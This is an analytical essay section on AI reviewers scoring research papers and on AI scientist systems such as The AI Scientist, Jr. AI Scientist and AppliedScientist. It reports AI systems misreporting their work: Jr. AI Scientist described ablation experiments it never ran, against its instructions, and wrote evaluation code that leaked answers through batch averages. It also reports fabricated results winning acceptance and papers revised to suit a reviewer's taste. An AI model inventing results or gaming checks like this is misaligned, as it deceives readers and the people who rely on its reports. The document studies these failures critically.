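In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the label "your own" raised the ratings of story choices, but the label "another language model" lowered them below those given without a label. The judges favored choices labeled as their own, but not machine-written ones in general, so a higher score for machine-written text is no evidence that AI reviewers favor it because another AI system wrote it. The score may reflect the prose itself, and most reviewers have no information about who or what wrote the text.

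### The incentive to say less

Authors who used an agent gain from describing it as an assistant. With ratings alone, Argon scored papers 0.42 points higher under the Writing statement than under the Agent statement, and Sonnet scored them 0.14 points higher. Authors can do this without lying, because "AI helped run the experiments" fits almost any division of labor. For example, the AI-use statement in Leysen's own paper states that Claude "helped design the experiments", wrote the code and drafted the text, and that the authors reviewed every step.

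Papers are penalized for disclosing the information that readers most want. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, computer scientists considered disclosure more necessary when the AI had done most of the work under loose supervision. But many disclosure statements reveal little. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions. According to the statement, a language model had polished the text and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design.

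Underreporting of AI use was common before AI reviewers could have caused it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, estimated that in early 2025, about 40 journal papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. They suggest that authors may fear bias in peer review, and that many don't know the rules or find them unclear. Their method can't distinguish light polishing from full drafting, so it is unknown how much of the undisclosed use is the kind that reviewers penalize.

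A conference is unlikely to notice the penalty by reading the reviews. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges preferred answers with a human label but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. A better test is to swap the statement and compare the decisions, as Leysen's team did. The team also suggests that conferences keep requiring the statement but remove it before an AI reviewer sees the paper. That would end the penalty for honesty but not any extra credit for machine prose. While the statement is visible, an author who lets a model write the paper and understates its role can get any such credit and avoid the penalty.

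## AI scientist papers scored by AI and by human reviewers

An AI scientist system does the research for a paper as well as the writing. These systems write papers faster than people can read them, so developers often have an AI reviewer score the papers and cite the scores as evidence that the system works. If AI reviewers favor machine-written papers, those scores are too high, and developers can find this out only by having people review the same papers.

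### How The AI Scientist produces and scores a paper

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. It works only on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. In the older version, people supply the code for a small experiment and the system modifies it. The newer version is given only a broad topic and writes its own code.

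The newer version first proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas too close to existing work. A model then writes and runs experiments in four stages: a first working version, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. In each stage, the system tries many variants of the code, repairs some that crash, and carries the best one forward. Finally, a model fills in a conference template from the system's notes and plots, adds citations, and revises the text after another model checks the figures. Each paper takes between a few hours and 15 hours.

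The Automated Reviewer then scores the result using OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, and the NeurIPS review guidelines. It reads the text of the PDF but not the code or the experiment logs. It writes five reviews, each of which lists strengths and weaknesses, rates the paper from 1 to 10 and recommends acceptance or rejection. The same model then acts as area chair and combines the five reviews into one decision.

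### Validation on conference papers

Lu and colleagues checked the Automated Reviewer by comparing its decisions with ICLR's on two sets of papers. The first set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training. The second came from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Guessing gives about 0.50.

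The human benchmark comes from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment mentioned earlier, in which two committees judged the same submissions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a version of the same paper with a long supplement, gives the counts. The second committee accepted 99 of the 206 papers that the first accepted, and rejected 462 of the 558 that the first rejected. Balanced accuracy is therefore (99/206 + 462/558) / 2 = 0.654, which the paper reports as 0.66.

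| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 52% | 17% |

The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 could mean that o4-mini had memorized some of the older decisions, or it could be chance, since the margins of error are 0.04 and 0.03. Either way, the reviewer predicts decisions on unseen papers about as well as one human committee predicts another's.

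But the human committee and the Automated Reviewer err in opposite directions. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted and seldom accepted one that the other had rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. This is partly due to its threshold for acceptance. When Yamada's team told a single-review version to reject papers if unsure, wrong acceptances fell from 45% to 18% and wrong rejections rose from 15% to 41%, while balanced accuracy barely changed. They kept the neutral instructions, which suit a conference trying to avoid rejecting good papers but are a poor choice for deciding whether a machine has produced a good one.

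The ICLR data also made the reviewer's task somewhat easier. Yamada and colleagues note that the accepted papers were final versions, revised after review, while the rejected ones were original submissions. They describe this as a possible bias against papers that revision could have made acceptable. A reviewer that favored polished papers would also have identified the accepted ones a little more easily, and the validation would have counted that preference as accuracy.

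### What the validation cannot detect

The larger problem is that people wrote nearly all of the validation papers. Suppose an AI reviewer's score is the sum of three parts: its estimate of the paper's quality, its general leniency, and a bonus that applies only if a model wrote the paper. A reviewer with no bonus and one with a two-point bonus would then get identical validation results on human-written papers. Their scores would differ only when the developers used them to review their own system's papers.

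Some of the 2025 papers were written with AI assistance. The word-frequency detector described earlier flagged 3.3% of that year's ICLR submissions. Even if a bonus for AI-assisted writing had reversed the decision on a fifth of those, balanced accuracy would have changed by less than one percentage point, well inside the margin of error.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, calls this kind of check endogenous because it comes from inside the system it is supposed to check. The survey contrasts it with a proof assistant or a laboratory assay, whose results don't depend on the model's opinion. The Automated Reviewer is separate from the models that write the papers, but it is also a language model, and in the experiments with abstracts, different models shared a preference for machine-written text.

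An AI reviewer can be more competent and still favor machine-written papers. In Kim and colleagues' study of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, specialists judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the top-rated human reviewer's for 48.6% of the papers. This is much stronger evidence of competence than agreement with ICLR's decisions. But the study did not compare human-written papers with machine-written ones, so it can't show whether GPT-5.2 would favor the latter.

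Even a small bonus matters when many papers are close to the threshold. Take an invented example in which a system's papers deserve an average score of 5.4, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and a paper needs 6 to pass. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share that passes is

1 − Φ((6 − 5.4) / 0.7) = 1 − Φ(0.86) ≈ 0.20

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. A bonus of 0.3 raises the average to 5.7, and the share becomes

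1 − Φ((6 − 5.7) / 0.7) = 1 − Φ(0.43) ≈ 0.33

The pass rate rises from 20% to 33%, so about two in five of the papers that pass do so only because of the bonus. With a higher threshold of 7, the pass rate rises from 1.1% to 3.2%, and about two in three of the passing papers depend on the bonus. The 0.3-point bonus is also invented, but it is within the range of the gaps that current AI reviewers showed in the simulated conference (0.14 to 0.33 points), whatever caused those gaps.

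### Three papers before human reviewers

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, with lower standards. This one collected negative results and accepted 70% of its submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

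One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The result is weak evidence about the system's typical paper, because people chose the three. According to the supplement, the system generated 161 ideas. The team picked three, and the system made 30 attempts at experiments on them and wrote 37 manuscripts. The team checked that the code ran and matched the idea, that the figures and citations displayed properly, and that the length was right, then chose one manuscript per idea. Nobody edited the text. Lu and colleagues argue that the system would have written the same papers without this selection, only at a higher total cost. That is true, but someone would still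 have had to find them among the rest.

Three papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. If each had the workshop's usual 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted 22% of the time. If each had only a 30% chance, at least one would be accepted 66% of the time.

The Automated Reviewer also scored the same three papers. With its usual instructions, it rated all three below the bar for a main conference. After the team adapted the instructions to a workshop, the reviewer passed one paper, the one that the human reviewers preferred. This agreement is encouraging, but a reviewer that passed one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of picking that paper.

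A proper test would need far more papers. If the difference between a paper's AI score and human score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers would need about 390 machine-written papers and as many human-written ones to detect favoritism of 0.3 points in 80% of attempts (2 × 1.5² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² ≈ 390). Both kinds of reviewer would have to score every paper.

The human reviewers also missed problems in the accepted paper, which tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a neural network combine familiar elements in new ways, and found that it doesn't. When the team checked the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. They also found that the text could lead readers to think the penalty acted on the network's hidden states, when it acted on the representations of its input. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 made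 this mistake. The team judged the paper a borderline accept for a workshop and thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. A human score is therefore a check on an AI reviewer's preferences in prose, but it is weak evidence that the research is correct.

### Whether newer models write better papers

Lu and colleagues ran the system with models released between 2023 and 2025 and had the Automated Reviewer score the papers. Papers from newer models scored higher. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the average scores (R² = 0.517), and the best recent papers scored close to what a workshop might accept. Each average rests on only three or six papers, but the overall trend is highly significant. Lu's team conclude that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

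A bonus for machine writing could produce this trend only if it grew as models improved, because every paper in the comparison was machine-written and would have received any fixed bonus. A growing bonus is possible. In the experiment with abstracts, GPT-4's text did better than GPT-3.5's with both models and human readers, but its lead was larger with the models. If papers follow the same pattern, the Automated Reviewer's trend is in the right direction but somewhat too steep.

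Another of the team's tests is less open to this objection. They kept the model the same and allowed the system between 4 and 32 attempts at the later experiments. Papers based on more attempts scored higher. Since the model didn't change, the prose should have been much alike, so the higher scores probably reflect better experiments. The error bars are too narrow, though, because the 30 scores behind each average come from only six papers, each reviewed five times.

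Evidence from outside the Automated Reviewer is more limited. Yamada and colleagues looked through papers from four models in the older version and judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's the best and GPT-4o's second. The Automated Reviewer's scores only partly match this ranking, though Yamada and colleagues write that the scores confirm it. Claude came first in all three research areas, but DeepSeek Coder, an open model, beat GPT-4o in two of them. The people who ranked the papers also developed the system, and they don't report in the supplement that they worked blind.

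Success at running experiments is a better guide because it doesn't depend on an AI reviewer's preferences. In the older version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 81 of 154 ideas into finished papers, while GPT-4o finished 43, often because it had trouble with the formatting. Two years later, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use per paper to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly every technical problem without help. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the improvement in engineering is clear. It also fits an estimate by the evaluation organization METR, which Lu's team cite, that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months.

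The papers did not improve as much. Kirgis and colleagues asked researchers who wrote the two original studies to grade the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1. The graders found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the conclusions too sweeping. They also disliked the prose, which one called "dense and heavily hedged", although the team had already asked the agents to make their papers more readable. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

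These graders had spent months on their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than a blind reviewer. But their objections were specific, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same ones. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Only one outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. If most AI reviewers strongly favored machine-written papers, one would expect more acceptances. But since both papers were bad, Kirgis's team can't tell whether the strict reviewers recognized bad research or would have rejected anything.

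There is good independent evidence that newer models carry out research better, but hardly any on how much the finished papers have improved. No one has asked human reviewers to score papers from a series of older and newer models in a blind review. Opus 4.8 has since had successors, and Kirgis's team planned to repeat the test with newer models.

### Jr. AI Scientist

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) reports both AI scores and human checks for a University of Tokyo system, which makes the conflict between them easier to see. The system has a narrower task than The AI Scientist. It receives one published paper with its source text and code, much as a new student might from a supervisor. It looks for weaknesses, proposes an improvement, and keeps changing the code until the results beat the original. Then it runs ablation studies and writes a paper.

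The team used three published papers as starting points and generated six new papers from each. An author who knew the original work well picked the best of each six. DeepReviewer, a small language model trained to write and score reviews, then rated these three papers and the public papers of earlier systems from 1 to 10:

| System | Papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, newer version | 3 | 2.75 |
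| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 |
| The AI Scientist, older version | 10 | 3.30 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 |
| Jr. AI Scientist, chosen papers | 3 | 5.75 |
| Jr. AI Scientist, all papers | 18 | 5.30 |

All 18 papers together still averaged 5.30, so selection does not explain the lead. A general bonus for machine writing does not explain it either, because models wrote most or all of the text in every row. But the new system had an advantage in its prose because it could consult the human authors' source text while describing the method and related work, and the earlier systems had no such text to follow. It also revised each draft in response to AI reviews, which may have raised its scores for reasons other than better research.

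DeepReviewer's ranking does not match human reviewers' scores very well. It gave its lowest average to the newer version of The AI Scientist, whose three public papers are presumably the workshop submissions. Its highest score for any of them was 3.25, yet human reviewers had given one an average of 6.33. The older version, built on older models, scored higher, but this may not be evidence against the claim that papers improve with newer models, because the formats differ. The workshop asked for four pages on something that had failed, and a reviewer trained on conference papers would probably mark down such a paper whoever wrote it.

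Miyai and colleagues then checked the manuscripts for accuracy against the code and the actual results. They found no citations of nonexistent papers and no methods that improperly used the test data. They did find irrelevant citations, unclear descriptions of methods, and claims about figures that the figures don't support. Some papers also described additional experiments that the system had never run, even though its instructions forbade this. The invented material was mostly in ablations and analyses, which readers are less likely to examine closely than the main results.

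The AI scores and the human checks only partly agree. DeepReviewer also tended to rate the author's favorites highly. But for one of the three starting points, two papers that the author had passed over scored 6.25 and 6.50, while the chosen one scored 6.00. The team read the two higher-scoring papers and found more invented numbers and claims in them. Two papers can't establish a rule, but the result makes sense because an invented ablation looks like thoroughness to a reviewer that has only the text. In the team's experience, inventing one could raise a paper's score.

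The risk report describes a subtler case. One task was to tell familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The usual test program handles the two kinds in separate batches. During development, the system repeatedly wrote code that adjusted each image's score using the average of its batch. Because each batch held only one kind of image, the average revealed part of the answer and raised the measured performance. The team say that an expert would spot the mistake in the code immediately. A paper that just reported the better numbers would give no reason for suspicion to an AI reviewer, or to a human reviewer without the code.

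No independent person scored these papers alongside those of the earlier systems, so the claim that Jr. AI Scientist writes better papers rests on DeepReviewer's scores. The developers of Jr. AI Scientist advise against using it for real submissions.

### Agents4Science

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where an AI system had to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organizers' account, which also appeared in *Nature Biotechnology*. The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored each of the remaining 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then reviewed each of the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organizers accepted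 48 papers.

The AI reviewers used the same instructions but very different parts of the scale:

| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini called one paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", but the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results. Because the organizers averaged the three scores, a paper with a generous 6 from Gemini needed only a 3 from each of the other two to reach the human stage.

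GPT-5's severity is surprising, since the same model scored ICLR papers more than two points above human reviewers in the test by Fichtl's group. The two studies used different scales, and Bianchi's team had also adjusted the instructions until the AI scores tracked human scores on past ICLR papers as closely as possible. An AI reviewer's leniency evidently depends on its instructions as well as on the model. Since the ICLR papers were mostly human-written, this calibration, like the validation of the Automated Reviewer, did not show whether AI and human scores also agree on machine-written papers.

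The three reviewers disagreed about the level of the scores but agreed moderately about which papers were better, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports almost the same correlation, 0.49, between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 60 ICLR submissions in the rewriting experiment. For those submissions, the correlation was 0.14 between two human reviewers and 0.15 between an AI reviewer and a human. AI reviewers thus agree with one another more than people do, on both human and machine papers. They may be detecting real quality that a single human reviewer judges inconsistently, or they may share the same preferences.

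The organizers did not publish the average human score, but their figures allow a rough guess. Gemini could give at most 6, and its scores differed from the human expert's by 2.73 points on average. If it scored nearly all 79 papers higher than the expert did, as its generally high scores suggest, the experts' average was at most about 3.3. The three AI reviewers together had given each of these papers at least 4.

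That difference of 0.7 points or more does not measure favoritism, because the conference had no human-written papers for comparison. AI reviewers that were lenient toward all papers would produce the same effect. The 79 papers were also those with the highest AI scores, which luck had probably inflated.

According to the authors' statements, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage, from the hypothesis to the writing, in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. This implies that the conference accepted roughly 12% of the fully AI-driven papers and 21% of the others. Bianchi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that human involvement made the papers better, but only about seven fully AI-driven papers were accepted, so a difference of this size could be chance (p ≈ 0.11). The gap doesn't suggest that reviewers favored papers with less human work. Models also wrote most of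 the text in the other papers, so the comparison can't show whether reviewers preferred machine prose.

Checks that did not depend on reviewers' taste found many problems. An automated search for every cited work flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 56% of the 253 papers. The AI reviewers also caught contradictions, such as a statistic given as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table.

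Miyai and colleagues submitted earlier versions of their three Jr. AI Scientist papers to the conference, which rejected them. The AI reviewers found the work technically sound and praised its thorough ablation studies, but objected to small improvements, modest novelty, too few comparisons and little theory. The team accepts these criticisms and points out that most accepted papers had human help. The praise for the ablations is less reassuring, because when the team checked the later papers, it found reported ablation experiments that had never been run.

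The Agents4Science organizers came close to being able to compare the gap between AI and human scores on machine-written papers with the gap on human-written ones, a test that the validation of AI reviewers lacks. They already had AI and human scores for ICLR papers, from calibrating the same three AI reviewers. But of the 253 submissions, they sent human experts only the 79 that the AI reviewers rated highest. If they had also sent a random sample, they could have made the comparison after adjusting for the different scales.

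## Research systems that revise papers to satisfy an AI reviewer

An AI scientist system can use an AI reviewer to guide its writing as well as to grade the finished paper. It may write several drafts and keep the one that scores highest, revise a draft in response to the reviewer's comments, or train its writing model on the scores. All three methods push papers toward whatever the reviewer scores highly. If the reviewer favors features unrelated to quality, even a modest preference for them can account for much of the gain in score.

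### Keeping the highest-scoring draft

Suppose a draft's score is the sum of its quality and the reviewer's taste, meaning everything else about the draft that affects the score. Quality and taste vary independently between drafts, and each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of ten drafts scores on average 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09 points more than an average one. Taste accounts for half of the variance in scores, so on average only half of that lead, 0.54 points, comes from better quality.

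With a standard deviation of q for quality and t for taste, the formula is

gain in quality = 1.54 × √(q² + t²) × q² / (q² + t²) = 1.54 q² / √(q² + t²)

The square root is the standard deviation of the scores, so 1.54 times the square root is the gain in score. The fraction q² / (q² + t²) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality, and therefore the share of the gain that is real. The table keeps q at 0.5 and changes only the taste:

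| Standard deviation of taste | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.34 |

When the reviewer has stronger tastes, the system looks more successful but its papers improve less. Writing more drafts widens the gap between the gain in score and the gain in quality. With 100 drafts, the top-scoring draft's expected lead over the average draft rises from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations of the score. In the original example, that is a lead of 1.77 points in score and 0.89 in quality.

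Taste and quality are independent in all of these cases, so selection still improves the paper. If they conflict, as when an invented experiment raises the score, selection can make the paper worse. With q at 0.5 and t at 1, the winning draft is worse than average if the correlation between taste and quality is below −0.5.

A fixed bonus for machine-written text would not affect which draft is chosen, since every draft would receive it. Selection magnifies only preferences that distinguish one draft from another, such as the preference for assertive claims in the rewriting experiments. Random error in the scores also helps some drafts win, but it averages out if the reviewer scores the winner again. Rescoring does not remove the effect of the reviewer's preferences, because the same reviewer will favor the same features again.

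### Revising toward comments and training on scores

Comments give a system more direction than a score does, because they name the changes the reviewer wants. Some of those changes are real corrections, but AI reviewers also make the same requests of very different papers. In the 60-paper experiment from *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. No comparable phrase appeared in human reviews of even 1% of papers. A system that answers every such question will tend to add the same material to all its papers.

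A writing model trained on an AI reviewer's scores also learns the reviewer's taste. CycleResearcher, which DeepReviewer scored in the Jr. AI Scientist study, learns from pairs of outputs that an AI reviewer has ranked by score. If quality and taste vary equally, as in the first example, the higher-scoring paper is the worse one in a quarter of the pairs. The model may then write to that taste even in papers the reviewer never sees.

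### How AppliedScientist revises a paper

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, tested a system that revises the research as well as the text. They gave it 30 ICLR papers and their code; 25 of the papers had been rejected and five were borderline acceptances. In each of five rounds, an AI agent read the latest feedback, edited the code, ran new experiments and updated the manuscript. The agent had to keep the paper's central contribution and record any criticism it could not address without replacing that contribution. Revising one paper took about nine hours and cost $65.

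The agent kept all its earlier drafts, results and reviews. The AI reviewer saw only the current manuscript and the literature it looked up, so it could not base a new score on its earlier ones. The agent did see its previous version's score, however, so the separation was incomplete. The system also used each review both to grade one version and to guide the next.

The researchers compared three ways of guiding the agent through five revisions of a paper. In the first, the original human reviews guided the first revision and the AI reviewer guided the other four. In the second, the AI reviewer guided all five. In the third, the agent received the same instruction every round, to criticize its own paper, and did not see the AI reviewer's reviews. Scores rose much more with the AI reviewer's guidance than with self-criticism. However, the same AI reviewer assigned the scores, so the difference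 may partly reflect revisions tailored to what it scores highly.

In the condition that began with human reviews, the average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for each paper's best version. All 30 papers reached at least 6 at their best, up from 12. Choosing the best of five scores inflates this gain, as the results for ten randomly chosen papers show:

| Version | Average score of ten papers |
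|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| First revision | 5.0 |
| Second revision | 5.1 |
| Third revision | 5.8 |
| Fourth revision | 5.7 |
| Fifth revision | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

The last version scored 0.5 points above the original, and the best version 1.3 points above. The standard deviation of scores between revisions of the same paper was about 1.1 points. If an unchanged paper received five scores with this much random variation, the highest would average about 1.25 points above the mean (1.16 × 1.1), more than the gain reported for all 30 papers. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Vats and colleagues also found that average scores rose over the rounds. But the last version is a fairer measure of progress than the best one.

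The researchers also had the Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI tool, score these versions without showing the agent the scores. Its average score rose from 5.50 to 6.15 at each paper's best version, a gain of 0.65 points compared with the internal reviewer's 1.16. If the best version was the one the Stanford Reviewer itself scored highest, luck inflated this gain too. The tool did not score the self-criticism condition, so its scores can't confirm that the AI reviewer's guidance worked better than self-criticism.

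Vats and colleagues conclude that the revisions improved the papers' quality rather than merely optimizing them for a single reviewer. The outside scores are good evidence that the improvement is not limited to one reviewer, but the Stanford Reviewer is also an AI system and may share the internal reviewer's biases. No human readers scored the revised papers.

The kinds of criticism the revisions resolved are more encouraging. The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, weak evidence or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. If better prose alone had won the reviewer over, complaints about novelty should have faded too. The researchers also checked 14 remaining novelty objections that cited earlier work, and all 23 cited papers existed and were relevant. The reviewer could not check the new experiments, because it read the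 manuscript but not the code.

### Revised papers and human readers

Human readers judged the results of the system in *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which revises only a paper's text and does not allow changes to tables of results. One model first searched for review criteria that predict a paper's citation count. A second model then repeatedly edited papers to score well on those criteria, starting each time from the highest-scoring version so far.

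Machine learning researchers and engineers compared 364 revised papers with the originals, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority preferred the revised paper in 287 cases (79%). The revised papers won about 74% of individual votes. This is the best evidence that revising a paper to raise an AI reviewer's score can produce a paper that people also prefer. It also suggests that machine revision helps full papers more than the short abstracts used in earlier experiments, where readers judging blind showed little preference.

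The comparison doesn't show that quality improved as much as the scores did. Repeated search raised the average gain for borderline papers from 1.46 to 3.33 points on the system's own criteria. The readers compared only the final versions with the originals, so their judgments don't show how much of the additional 1.87 points was real improvement. They also judged which paper was better, which doesn't require checking every reworded claim. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the editing model may have introduced subtle inaccuracies, and that a measure stops being reliable once people or AI systems optimize for it.

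### A reviewer from another model family

One obvious remedy is to have one company's model write the paper and another's review it. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system that does this by default, usually with Claude as the writer and a GPT model as the reviewer. In one overnight run on a single paper, the review score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 over four rounds, while the system ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence did not support. Removing those claims corrected the paper, regardless of the reviewer's preferences. But Yang and colleagues say the run does not show that a reviewer from a different model family works better. They also warn that repeated revision can overfit a paper to its reviewer's preferences.

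A reviewer from a different model family should help most with a model's preference for its own writing and with mistakes that related models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrated less accurate models because the judges accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own provider or family. A preference that all models share is harder to remove. In the abstracts experiment, models preferred machine-written text about equally whether or not they had written it, so changing the reviewer would have made little difference.

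The benefit can be limited. If the variance of taste in the first example (0.25) consists of 0.15 for taste that both families share and 0.10 for taste peculiar to the first reviewer, the winning draft's lead of 1.09 points consists of 0.54 points of quality, 0.33 of shared taste and 0.22 of individual taste. An outside reviewer with the same shared taste would confirm a gain of 0.87 points, because it would remove only the part due to individual taste. If the system instead chose drafts by the average of both reviewers' scores, and each had its own individual taste, the gain in quality would rise from 0.54 to 0.57. Averaging the scores of an unlimited number of such reviewers would raise it only to 0.61.

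Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same errors when they choose the better of two answers. On one set of questions, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. For six leading models with an average correlation of 0.44, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of information is

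6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) ≈ 1.9

Adding five weaker open models raised this figure to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models (91.5% compared with 93.3%). These were general judging tasks, and the pattern may differ for reviewing papers. Still, Hossain and colleagues give good reason to doubt that models from different companies judge independently. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* also describes mixed panels as partly independent, and predicts that this independence will shrink as models become more alike.

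Giving the reviewer more evidence may help more than switching to a different model family. Jiang, Feng and colleagues found in *BadScientist* (2025) that AI reviewers gave acceptance-level scores to papers with fabricated results, sometimes after noting concerns about integrity. ARIS therefore has a reviewer compare the manuscript's claims with the raw results, and another check examines the code behind those results. An audit by Luo and colleagues, cited by Liu, Wang and colleagues in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), supports this approach. Auditors looking for hidden flaws in AI-run research were right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% of the time when they also had records of the work. A reviewer with those records can still favor certain styles of prose, but it is more likely to notice a missing experiment in a well-written paper.

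### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Liu's group also developed a mathematical model of how a whole field adapts to its reviewers. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they plan around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, whose rewards are less certain. Reviewers either check claims carefully or rely on proxies, which are signs of merit that take little effort to check, such as presentation and standard experimental structure. People and AI systems can use any of these strategies, and each strategy spreads when it brings greater rewards than the alternative.

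In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. Acceptance-oriented work costs 0.1 and exploratory work costs 0.2. An author's average payoff is the chance of acceptance minus the cost:

| Research | Careful review | Proxy review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |

If a share y of reviews relies on proxies, authors benefit equally from acceptance-oriented and exploratory research when 0.35 + 0.20y = 0.45 − 0.20y, or y = 0.25. Above that share, authors switch to acceptance-oriented work. Further assumptions are that this work adds to reviewers' workload and that reviewers switch to proxies once more than half of authors do it. Each change encourages the other, so the field settles into either exploratory research with careful review or acceptance-oriented research with proxy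 review, depending on where it starts.

Both outcomes have an acceptance rate of 65%, so the number of published papers would not reveal a problem. Liu and colleagues assign a scientific value of 1 to an accepted exploratory paper and 0.6 to an accepted acceptance-oriented one. The value per submission is 0.65 in the first outcome and 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 in the second. This 40% loss follows from the assumed 0.6. If an acceptance-oriented paper were worth 1.2 instead, the second outcome would produce 0.78 and be the better one, although authors and reviewers would behave as before.

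The two stable outcomes also depend on the assumptions. Exploratory work must be the better choice for authors under careful review and the worse one under proxy review, and reviewers' preferred strategy must change with what authors do. When the researchers removed the effect of authors' choices on reviewers, both starting points they tested led to careful review. Both starting points led to proxy review when acceptance-oriented authors produced twice as many papers. This second case may be more relevant to AI scientist systems, which can produce many papers cheaply.

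In this model, a gap opens between acceptance and scientific value if proxy review rewards signs of merit that take little effort to produce, whether a person or a machine produces them. Reviewers don't have to prefer machine-written text. Careful audits of more than 75% of submissions would reverse the cycle in the model, but that figure comes from the same illustrative numbers. Applying the model to a real conference would require measuring whether proxy review favors acceptance-oriented work and whether a heavier workload makes reviewers check less.
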